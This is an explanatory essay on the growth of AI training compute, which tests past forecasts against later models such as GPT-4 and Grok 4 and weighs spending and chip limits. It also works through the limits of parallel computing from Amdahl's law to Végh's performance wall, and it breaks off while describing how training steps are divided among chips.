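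Errors in the comparison also make little difference, because the trend line is so steep. Lohn and Musser put the Apollo program at 2.2% of GDP a year and Carey put it at about 0.5%, but this fourfold disagreement shifts the date by only seven months. A second calculation in CSET's *AI and Compute*, about the supply of chips, is similarly insensitive to error. Lohn and Musser roughly estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year, and calculated that by December 2025 a single training run on the trend line would need every chip in every data center for three years. If they were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would be December 2026.

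They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have broken. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, while the trend implied about 20,000. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) had made the point more forcefully the year before. It found that the computing used in the largest training runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years.

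Lyzhov's evidence was less certain than it looks on a chart. An earlier calculation for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, gave 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have meant that the trend was roughly continuing. Lyzhov got 2 × 10²³, and a reader who thought he had confused chips with boards of chips revised that to 6 × 10²². Much of this fortyfold range came from an ambiguous sentence in a DeepMind blog post about how many chips had trained each version of the program, and for how long.

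### What happened instead

The table lists some of the largest training runs from AlexNet to Grok 4. The figures come from OpenAI, Carey, Lohn and Musser, and Epoch AI's database of models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since the row above | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | | |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 320,000× | 3.3 months |
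| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2× | 32 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67× | 5.6 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24× | 6.1 months |

Grok 4 came 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months over that period, it would have doubled 27 times, growing by a factor of 170 million to about 2.8 × 10³¹ FLOP in July 2025. It actually grew by a factor of 3,100, which is 11.6 doublings, or one every eight months. The projection was therefore 55,000 times larger than the compute used to train Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the projected training run would have cost $27 trillion, more than the US economy produced in 2021.

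This is the harshest way to judge the forecast, because AlphaGo Zero lay far above the fitted line. Lohn and Musser's version of the line was at about a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021 and would have reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 used about a thousandth of that. OpenAI expected the trend to last several more years and Brockman expected five, but by either measure both were wrong. Five years at the old rate would have multiplied training compute by about 200,000, but GPT-4, released near the end of that period, used 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

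Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the growth rate could not last, but it fell for a different reason than the one they gave. Growth slowed when the largest runs cost a few million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, a fortieth of what Carey thought a company could afford. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while Carey's path requires five- to eightfold growth a year. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's, a single run would cost as much as US GDP in the late 2030s, a decade after CSET's latest date.

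Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on massive increases in computing. They were largely wrong about this, since the computing used in the largest training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. But one of their side calculations held up well. They estimated that training a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4, which appeared fourteen months later, is a little over half of that.

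### Two trends mistaken for one

Why did growth stop for almost three years and then resume? Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 notable systems, far more than OpenAI had, and proposed that the data contain more than one trend:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All (19) | 21.3 months | 17–29 |
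| 2010–2022 | Regular scale (72) | 5.7 months | 4–9 |
| September 2015–2022 | Large scale (16) | 9.9 months | 8–17 |

The large-scale group begins with AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind. Its members needed about a hundred times as much computing as ordinary systems of the same date, presumably because large companies had begun to pay for them. OpenAI's series starts with ordinary systems and ends with large-scale ones, so fitting a line through it counts a single jump as part of the growth rate. The jump is about the right size to explain the discrepancy. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are 18.3 doublings apart, and a hundredfold jump accounts for 6.6 of them. The other 11.7 took about 5.2 months each, close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues measured for ordinary systems. Lyzhov's comparison began just after the jump, so it had the opposite problem.

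The grouping is the weak point, because Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale systems by intuition and then found a statistical rule that picks out the same ones. They say they are not confident in the distinction and that the large-scale group's slower growth might be noise. Later training runs suggest that the slower growth was noise. The large-scale line stood at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022, and doubling every 9.9 months would have brought it to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by July 2025. Grok 4 used 35 times as much. A record-setting model should be above a line fitted through the middle of its group, but not by a factor of 35. Doubling every 5.7 months from the same point gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of what Grok 4 used.

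In 2024, with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI dropped the two groups and followed the ten largest models at any given time. Their training compute had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010, but the rate had slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Early experiments may have been small for the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters at around 10²² FLOP, but Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

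The 4.2-fold figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master. Including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI excluded the two because most of their computing went into playing simulated games to produce training data, which was unusual at the time. This is less unusual now because developers train language models on reasoning that the models generate, so the case for excluding the two programs has weakened.

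Epoch AI summarized the growth as 4–5-fold a year and recommended that rate as the starting point for forecasts. It tested the rate by projecting forward from GPT-3. Fourfold annual growth gives 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models released in those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, were trained with 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But both models were in the data used to calculate the rate. With only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between 3-fold and 7-fold annual growth, and those two rates give forecasts for March 2023 that differ by a factor of about nine.

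Grok 4 is a fairer test, because it came out fourteen months after the data ended. Growth of 4–5-fold a year from Gemini Ultra would reach between 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. The match depends on one company, because Epoch AI's estimates for two other leading models of that year are much lower, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it labels the second speculative.

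### Putting a ceiling on spending

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built a spending limit into her estimate of how much training compute developers would be able to afford. Her calculation combines the computing that a dollar buys, the amount a developer is willing to spend on one run, and a cap on that amount, which rises as the economy grows. Until spending reaches the cap, training compute grows as computing gets cheaper and developers spend more. After that, it can grow only as computing gets cheaper or the cap rises.

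Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* follows Cotra in treating about 1% of US GDP, which was $233 billion in 2021, as the important threshold. Grok 4 cost 0.2% of that. If costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found, the largest run will reach the threshold in mid-2032. The earlier Epoch AI paper found faster growth, about 3.1-fold a year between 2009 and 2022, which would move the date to around the end of 2030. At Grok 4's price of roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $233 billion would buy 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and considerably more if computing keeps getting cheaper.

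Once spending reaches the cap, training compute would grow only as fast as computing per dollar, which has improved about 1.35-fold a year. Its doubling time would lengthen from about six months to more than two years. A straight trend line and Cotra's model therefore give similar forecasts for the late 2020s but very different ones for 2040.

It also matters whether the cap applies to the cost of one run or to the cost of buying the hardware. Epoch AI's $490 million is the cost of using chips for one run, and the same chips can do other work for years afterward. Buying them costs far more. Colossus, which trained Grok 4, has about $7 billion of hardware. Somebody must pay for the machine before the run can start, so purchases will probably reach 1% of GDP several years before the cost of any one run does.

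### Forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models of 2025. Epoch AI extrapolates from growth of 4–5-fold a year since 2010, because it finds no single compelling reason to expect investment, data, chips or power to interrupt that growth before 2030. A thousandfold increase in five years is almost exactly fourfold a year, the bottom of that range.

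The projection assumes that investors will pay about $200 billion for the machines behind a leading model, which Epoch AI thinks they might do if AI companies' revenue keeps tripling each year. It also assumes that developers can use text, images and computer-generated data to make up for a shortage of good human writing. Epoch AI considers three things most likely to move growth away from the trend: a change in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or power, and AI that automates much of AI research, which could speed up growth.

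If the projection starts from Grok 4, it implies a training run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is hard to reconcile with Pilz and colleagues' forecast that the largest machine in June 2030 will have the computing power of 20 million H100s. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, that machine would need two years for the run, or about one year at 8-bit precision. To finish sooner, developers would have to use several sites for one run, or the largest site would have to grow faster than Pilz and colleagues expect. Epoch AI expects developers to spread large jobs over several data centers.

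Training compute is also limited by the share of the world's chips that one run can use. According to *AI in 2030*, a leading run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts. Epoch AI expects that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, more slowly than training compute, and points out that runs have room to take a larger share. That room is limited, because if runs grow fourfold a year purely by using more chips, the share reaches 40% after five years at that rate of capacity growth. Longer runs or faster growth in capacity would slow the rise. Capacity tripled in 2025, and if it keeps tripling every year, the share reaches only about 10% after five years.

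Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives newer figures that cover all of a company's computing, not just training. They show OpenAI's capacity growing fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. This is similar to the trend in training compute. Epoch AI expects about another fourfold increase in 2026, since OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing to $50 billion.

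Epoch AI doubts that fourfold annual growth can last much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the world's total. Sustaining fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

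This repeats Carey's argument with better data and a slower trend. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) had already called the growth in training compute unsustainable when the compute used in the largest runs was doubling about every seven months. Forecasters have repeatedly made the same claim since 2018, and each time they were right about the rate they examined. But the calculation gives the latest possible date for a slowdown, and the only slowdown so far came years before the money would have run out.

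### Why training runs and machines can part ways

OpenAI's fourfold growth in capacity did not lead to fourfold growth in its largest training run. Each earlier version of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, reportedly used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

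AI companies had enough hardware for larger training runs. At 40% of peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024 could have done GPT-4.5's estimated training in about five days, and those it had at the end of 2025 could have done Grok 4's in nine days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. He expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

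One reason developers held back was the disappointing result of the last big run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Developers had also found another use for their chips in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI credits this method with breakthrough results on several benchmarks, and notes that models improve as developers use more computing for it. This computing also counts as training compute, but developers can apply reinforcement learning to a model of moderate size, and while the method is new, researchers can learn more from many small experiments than from one very large run.

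The remaining capacity serves users. Epoch AI expects that answering requests over a model's lifetime will take about as much computing as training it did. A company that gains many customers must therefore buy many more chips, even if its training runs stay the same size. In 2018, OpenAI wrote that most computing for neural networks already went to running finished models, but concluded that companies therefore had large reserves of chips they could switch to training.

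Growth in the largest machines therefore raises the limit on how much computing a developer could use to train a model, but it doesn't show how much anyone will use. Epoch AI attributes only about 40% of the past growth in training compute among the ten largest models to larger numbers of chips. Faster chips and longer runs account for the rest. Whether a developer can keep more and more chips busy on one model is a separate, technical question.

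### Estimating a figure that developers keep private

OpenAI could write *AI and compute* because researchers published how they had trained their systems, which most leading developers no longer do. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it rated fewer than a third of its estimates as high-precision. When a developer reveals the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or the chips used and the length of the run, Epoch AI's calculation resembles one of OpenAI's two methods. Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's test scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose training compute it knows.

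When Epoch AI tried this on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was more than fourfold. The method fails for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores also depend on the computing they use during the test. Epoch AI gives no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

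Even the record, Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, is uncertain. Epoch AI based it on what is known about the model's predecessor, Grok 3, and on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague. It estimates that the run took 246 million hours of H100 time, equivalent to using all 200,000 chips of Colossus for 51 days. To do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have needed to reach 57% of their 16-bit peak. At the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3.

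Little has been published about the computing used to train models released in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch AI had projected from the trend that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If the largest run had grown 4–5-fold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP around the beginning of 2026 and 2.5–3.3 × 10²⁷ by September. Either a developer has trained such a model without publishing the figure, or the largest runs have fallen behind the trend. OpenAI could have trained a model of that size in less than two months with the chips it had at the end of 2025.

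## Why adding processors may stop helping

A large job may not be able to use all the chips available to it. In almost every computation, some steps have to wait for the results of others, and while one processor works on those steps, the rest are idle. This is the oldest argument for a limit on parallel machines. In the early 1980s, some specialists concluded from it that a computer with thousands of processors would never run important programs much more than a hundred times as fast as a single processor.

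### Amdahl's law

The argument comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, whose 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* defended the single fast processor against proposals to connect many slower ones. He reported that for about ten years, 40% of the instructions that computers executed had been "housekeeping", or managing data. This work appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not speed it up. Designers might halve it on a machine dedicated to one purpose, but he thought it highly improbable that they could cut it to a third. Even if everything else took no time, the remaining housekeeping would limit the machine to five to seven times its sequential speed.

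Amdahl also argued against multiple processors on economic grounds. Data at the time suggested that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so a single machine with twice the hardware would be four times as fast. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and run only 1.8 times as fast. Designers can no longer rely on building a much faster single processor instead, because single-processor speeds have grown more slowly since the early 2000s.

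His paper contains no formula, but the law that now bears his name is easy to derive. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one processor, and a share s of that time, the serial fraction, goes to work that nobody can divide. If N processors split the rest evenly, it takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new one:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/s. A job with a serial fraction of 0.1% can therefore never run more than 1,000 times as fast as on one processor. If the job takes 1,000 hours on one processor, the serial part takes one hour, and adding processors gives these results:

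| Processors | Time | Speedup | Speedup per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.9 hours | 9.9 | 99% |
| 100 | 11.0 hours | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 hours | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 hours | 909 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 hour and 4 seconds | 999 | 0.1% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 processors saves 54 minutes, and adding another 990,000 saves six more. A buyer would stop adding processors long before reaching the ceiling. In this formula, though, an extra processor never makes the job slower.

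### Karp's wager

In 1984, manufacturers announced the first commercial machines with hundreds or thousands of processors. Denning (1988) writes in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that this brought latent doubts about such machines into the open. Bell, Bailey and colleagues recall the usual objection in *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize*: if even 1% of a computation cannot run in parallel, the speedup cannot exceed 100.

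Alan Karp, a scientist at IBM, shared these doubts. At a conference in 1985 he heard about systems with 1,000 and 4,000 processors and a proposal for one with a million, although nobody had shown good speedups even on much smaller machines. He offered $100 to the first person to demonstrate a speedup of at least 200 on a general-purpose parallel computer by the end of 1995. He told a reporter that he offered the prize because he didn't think anyone could do it, and that it was only $100 because somebody might. The winner had to run three complete scientific applications, and Karp excluded "embarrassingly parallel" jobs, which consist of independent pieces. A speedup of 200 requires less than 0.5% of the work to be serial.

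Gordon Bell, who headed the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation, didn't expect a winner either. To keep people interested in the meantime, he offered $1,000 of his own money each year for the best speedup. Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy, who were judges, write in *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987* that they expected the first winner to reach a speedup of 50 or less. Researchers in parallel computing were more optimistic. Denning says that two decades after Amdahl raised his doubts, these researchers had never considered them binding, and many were close to showing speedups nearly proportional to the number of processors.

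The contest also showed that speedup can be a misleading measure, because it can rise even when the job takes longer. One entrant, Paul Fischer of MIT, got a speedup of 7.2 on 32 processors equipped for fast vector arithmetic. When he switched the vector units off, his speedup rose to 16, but the job took almost 100 times as long. The speedup rose because slower processors spend a smaller share of their time waiting for each other.

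### The Sandia experiment

Robert Benner, John Gustafson and Gary Montry of Sandia National Laboratories won both prizes in March 1988, nearly eight years before Karp's deadline. They used an NCUBE computer with 1,024 processors, each with only 512 kilobytes of its own memory. *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes three programs, which simulated a wave passing a barrier, an unstable flow of gas and a beam bending under a load.

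They first measured fixed-size speedup, the gain when the problem stays the same size. For the wave program, they took a grid of 192 by 192 points, which fits in one processor's memory, and divided it into 1,024 patches of 6 by 6. One processor took 12,780 seconds and 1,024 processors took 20, a speedup of 637. If the work had divided perfectly, it would have taken 12.5 seconds. Of the 7.5 extra seconds, 4.2 went to very short program loops, which each processor ran inefficiently, 2.6 to messages between processors, and 0.7 to loading the program and to input and output. The serial fraction they calculated from the speedup, 0.06%, is therefore mostly overhead from cutting the problem into tiny pieces.

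They then measured scaled speedup, for which the problem grows with the number of processors. Each of the 1,024 processors received a full patch of 192 by 192 points. This run took 12,824 seconds, only 0.3% longer than one processor had needed for a single patch. No single processor could hold the whole problem, but the researchers calculated that one with enough memory would have taken five months, which gives a scaled speedup of 1,020.

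| Program | Fixed-size speedup | Scaled speedup | Serial fraction, fixed size | Serial fraction, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 637 | 1,020 | 0.06% | 0.0003% |
| Gas flow | 519 | 1,009 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Beam | 502 | 1,019 | 0.1% | 0.0005% |

Larger patches helped because a processor calculates every point in its patch but sends its neighbors only the points along the edges. Doubling the length of a patch's sides quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data to send. The wave program performed fewer than two arithmetic operations per byte sent or received with the smallest patches, and 54 with the largest.

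The group entered the fixed-size results in the contest, so they beat Karp's threshold without enlarging the problem. These results contradicted the belief that practical programs have serial fractions of several percent, but not Amdahl's formula. The scaled results addressed the separate question of whether the problem needs to stay the same size.

### What changes when the problem grows

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that outside academic research, hardly anyone runs the same problem on ever larger machines. Users with a faster computer choose a finer grid or a more complex model, and what stays roughly constant is the time they are willing to wait. He therefore started from the parallel run. Suppose it takes one unit of time on N processors, and the serial part takes up a share s of that time. A single processor would need the same s for the serial part and N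 times as long for the rest, so

S = s + (1 − s) × N = N − s × (N − 1)

This speedup rises linearly with N, without limit, as long as s stays the same. In the large wave run, s was 0.34%, and the formula gives the reported speedup of 1,020.

Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas differ partly because they use the same letter for different quantities. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson defined the serial share as a fraction of the parallel run's time. If serial work takes up 1% of the time on one processor, as in Amdahl's formula, the speedup on 1,024 processors is 91. If it takes up 1% of the parallel run, the speedup is 1,014, but the serial work is then a far smaller share of the time the job would take on one processor.

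Converting one serial fraction into the other removes the contradiction. The overhead in the large wave run was 44 seconds, and one processor would have needed 13.1 million seconds for the job, so Amdahl's serial fraction, s, was about 0.0003%. Putting this value into his formula again gives a speedup of 1,020. The formula holds for both problems, but the maximum speedup, 1/s, rises from about 1,700 for the small problem to about 300,000 for the large one. Denning also treated both kinds of speedup as consequences of Amdahl's law under different assumptions about problem size.

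Scaling up a problem adds work that the speedup figures don't include. The Sandia group kept the number of time steps constant, but a finer grid needs shorter steps, so the large wave run covered only 1/32 of the period that the small one did. For the beam, they reported the time per 100 rounds of calculation, and the largest version would have needed more than a week to reach a solution. With 1,024 processors, a user who wants to simulate the same period in the same running time can make the grid only about ten times finer in each direction, not 32 times.

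In that case the patches also shrink as the machine grows, though very slowly. With 1,024 processors they would measure about 60 by 60 points, large enough for the NCUBE to run at nearly full speed. With a billion processors they would measure only 6 by 6, a size at which the NCUBE lost more than a third of its speed. So even a problem that scales well eventually reaches a limit if the user won't wait longer, but for this one the limit is far beyond the 13.8 million cores of LineShine, the leader of the TOP500.

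### Végh's performance wall

Since 2017, the Hungarian researcher János Végh has argued that Amdahl's law limits the size of supercomputers and that scaled speedup has hidden this limit. *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (Végh, 2017) claims to derive an absolute bound on their performance.

Végh (2019), in *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing*, begins by applying Amdahl's law to everything that keeps processors waiting. He counts the operating system, the time signals take to travel, and the wait for the slowest processor as part of an effective serial fraction. This is reasonable because Amdahl himself listed causes other than program code, and the Sandia group's serial fractions combined all their losses in the same way.

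Végh then argues that the serial fraction has a minimum, because something has to start the processors and collect their results. In his example, the HPL run of China's Sunway TaihuLight lasted 13,298 seconds, or about 2 × 10¹³ processor clock ticks. If starting and finishing go through the operating system, they take about 20,000 ticks, so the serial fraction cannot be below 10⁻⁹. In a machine the size of a stadium, a signal takes about 1,000 ticks to cross and return.

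These delays are real, but their length is fixed, so they take up a smaller share of a longer job, as Végh acknowledges. A job of 100 days would lower his minimum by a factor of 650 if the processors had to coordinate only at the beginning and end. The minimum is a serious constraint only for jobs whose processors must coordinate repeatedly.

A further premise is that the overhead grows with the machine, because one processor has to contact the others one at a time. If each contact takes a share c of the job's single-processor time, the total time becomes

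T = s + (1 − s)/N + c × N

Beyond about 1/√c processors, the last term grows faster than the middle one shrinks, so each extra processor makes the job slower. If c is one trillionth, the turning point is a million processors. *Finally, how many efficiencies the supercomputers have?* (Végh, 2020) puts it at a few million for current machines, depending strongly on the machine and the job. A job with 100 times as much work has a c 100 times smaller, so its turning point is ten times as high.

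Builders can also avoid contacting processors one at a time. The Sandia group had each processor that received the program pass it on to others, so the number of processors with a copy doubled at every step. Loading 512 processors took 1.3 seconds this way, compared with 61 seconds one by one. This relay method needs ten steps for 1,024 processors and 24 for LineShine's 13.8 million cores. Végh accepts that grouping processors raises the limit but maintains that the basic limitation remains. With a relay, the overhead grows so slowly that a problem that grows with the machine can keep benefiting from more processors.

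Finally, Végh considers scaled speedup a misreading of Amdahl's terms that neglects the work of organizing the processors. *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020) similarly objects that people have used scaled speedup outside its range of validity. But Gustafson's s can include organizing work. His speedup line would level off only if that work took up a growing share of the parallel run, which has to be measured. In the wave program, overhead rose from 0.2% of the running time on four processors to 0.34% on 1,024. This is reassuring for machines of that size, but it doesn't show what would happen with millions of processors.

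Végh's forecasts offer a more direct test. In 2019, on what he called very optimistic assumptions, he expected a machine with a billion processors to stay below 10 exaflop/s on HPL. For applications resembling HPCG, another supercomputer benchmark, he expected less than 10 petaflop/s. No machine has reached 10 exaflop/s on HPL, but four have exceeded 10 petaflop/s on HPCG, according to TOP500: LineShine (22.0), El Capitan (17.4), Fugaku (16.0) and Frontier (14.1). In a revision of his 2020 paper that discusses the 2021 rankings, Végh also wrote that Frontier and Aurora, another American machine, had shown no sign of life. Both have since exceeded an exaflop/s on HPL.

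### His method applied to LineShine

Végh estimates the effective serial fraction by solving Amdahl's formula for s. With E for efficiency, the speedup divided by the number of processors, this gives

s = (1 − E) / (E × (N − 1))

He defines E as a machine's benchmark speed divided by its theoretical peak, and N as its number of cores, the units within a chip that can each run their own instructions. LineShine has 13.79 million cores and reached 2.198 of a possible 2.736 exaflop/s on HPL, an efficiency of 80%, which implies a serial fraction of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. On HPCG it reached 0.8% of peak, which implies a serial fraction of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 500 times as large.

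If a program's serial fraction stayed constant, adding cores could never make a machine with efficiency E more than 1/(1 − E) times as fast. LineShine could then reach at most 11 exaflop/s on HPL, about five times its present speed, and would gain less than 1% on HPCG.

Comparing machines built from the same parts tests this claim. LUMI in Finland has the same processors and network as Frontier. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists LUMI's HPCG speed as 1.2% of its HPL speed, so its HPCG speed is an even smaller share of its peak speed. By Végh's method, a larger LUMI could be at most about 1.2% faster. Frontier has 3.3 times as many cores as LUMI and is 3.1 times as fast on HPCG.

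Another pair looks worse for large machines. Alps in Switzerland has 2.6 times as many cores as ExxonMobil's Discovery 6, with the same chips and network, but is only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG. That increase is still far more than the method allows. On HPL, the two machines have the same speed per core. Alps may have lost efficiency on HPCG because of its size, or its owners may have run the benchmark on only part of the machine. The list gives only total cores, not the number used, and Végh notes that recent entrants have often used only about a tenth of their cores. The same uncertainty applies to LineShine's 500-fold difference.

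Végh's method wrongly treats a share of theoretical peak as parallel efficiency. Amdahl's speedup compares many processors with one processor running the same program. A single processor usually falls short of its own peak, and adding processors doesn't cause that loss. In the Sandia gas-flow program, one processor ran at 40% of the best speed the researchers had seen from it, and all 1,024 together also ran at 40%. Végh's method would give a serial fraction of 0.15% and a maximum speedup of about 680, but the researchers reported a scaled speedup of 1,009.

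### Why HPCG is slow on every node

HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) solves equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. The processor fetches each nonzero coefficient from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A 64-bit coefficient and its position take up about 12 bytes, so each operation requires roughly 6 bytes of data. HPL solves equations with few or no zero coefficients, and can use each number many times while it is in the chip's small, fast memory.

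LineShine has about 45,000 processor chips, each with 304 cores and a peak speed of about 60 trillion FLOP/s. To run HPCG at that speed, each chip would have to read about 360 terabytes a second from its memory. An Nvidia H100's memory supplies a little over 3 terabytes a second. At that rate, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time, even if it ran alone.

If one LineShine chip working alone reached 1% of its peak on HPCG, then connecting 45,000 chips would have reduced their combined speed by only a fifth, since the whole machine reaches 0.8%. Doubling the number of chips would double the total memory speed, because each chip has its own memory. Slow memory therefore makes HPCG inefficient at every size, but it does not limit how large the machine can usefully be.

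Communication causes some of the loss, but it does not seem to be the main cause. HPCG makes all processors combine their results at every round, and Végh blames such exchanges for the low scores. If they were the main cause, larger machines should do worse. Yet Fugaku, with 7.6 million cores, runs HPCG at 3.6% of its HPL speed, compared with 2.8% for CHIE-4, which has 0.66 million cores. Végh credits Fugaku's efficiency mainly to the clever placing and use of its on-chip memory.

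### Which tasks have a ceiling

If a job's size is fixed and its steps depend on one another, there is a limit to how many processors can speed it up. Bell and colleagues cite a simulation on Anton 2, a special-purpose computer for simulating molecules. The simulation covered a protein and its surroundings, with 23,558 atoms in total, on a machine with 33,792 cores, or fewer than one atom per core. The designers considered this near the practical limit of parallelism. Researchers can't make the protein larger to use more cores, and they have to calculate each moment before the next.

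Other problems grow but divide unevenly among processors. Denning's example is a program that searches an image for contours. Every processor can search its own part of the image, but when the program joins contours into larger features, processors whose parts contain few contours have little to do. Moving work between processors during the run can reduce this idle time. How much this helps depends on the image, so no single number describes the limit.

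Grid simulations have no known limit on detail, provided the user will wait longer for finer grids. In 2016, a Chinese team ran a single program on all of TaihuLight's more than 10 million cores to simulate the weather at a resolution of half a kilometer. The program ran at 8 petaflop/s, about 9% of the machine's speed on the HPL benchmark, and simulated about 26 days of weather per day. At that rate, simulating a century would take nearly four years. A larger machine could shorten the wait only until each core's patch of the grid became too small.

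Independent jobs, such as code-breaking by exhaustive search, have no known ceiling either.

Neither Amdahl's argument nor Végh's therefore sets a limit that applies to every job. Amdahl's serial fraction is specific to a job and its size, and Végh's limits depend on how long the job runs, how the processors start and how often they must coordinate. Neither argument rules out further gains on jobs that need almost no coordination. Training a neural network needs a great deal of coordination, because thousands of chips work on one model and have to combine their results after every step.

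## Training one model on very many chips

Developers train a neural network in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of tokens (fragments of words) through the model and calculate the gradient, which shows for every parameter how a small change would affect the model's errors. They then adjust all the parameters slightly. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the chips can't work on two steps at once. To use more chips, developers have to divide the work within a step, or put more work into each step and take fewer of them.

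### Four ways to divide a step

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate how large a training run can become before moving data takes longer than arithmetic. They consider four ways of dividing a training step among chips, which large runs combine.

The simplest way to spread training over many chips is to divide the data. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then add up their gradients. This requires each group to receive about two numbers per parameter, however few tokens it has processed, so a group with too few tokens finishes its arithmetic quickly and waits for the exchange. For servers with eight H100 chips, linked by the usual InfiniBand network, the figures of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph imply that the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic if a group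 processes fewer than about 13,000 tokens per step. A batch of 4 million tokens can therefore keep about 300 groups busy.

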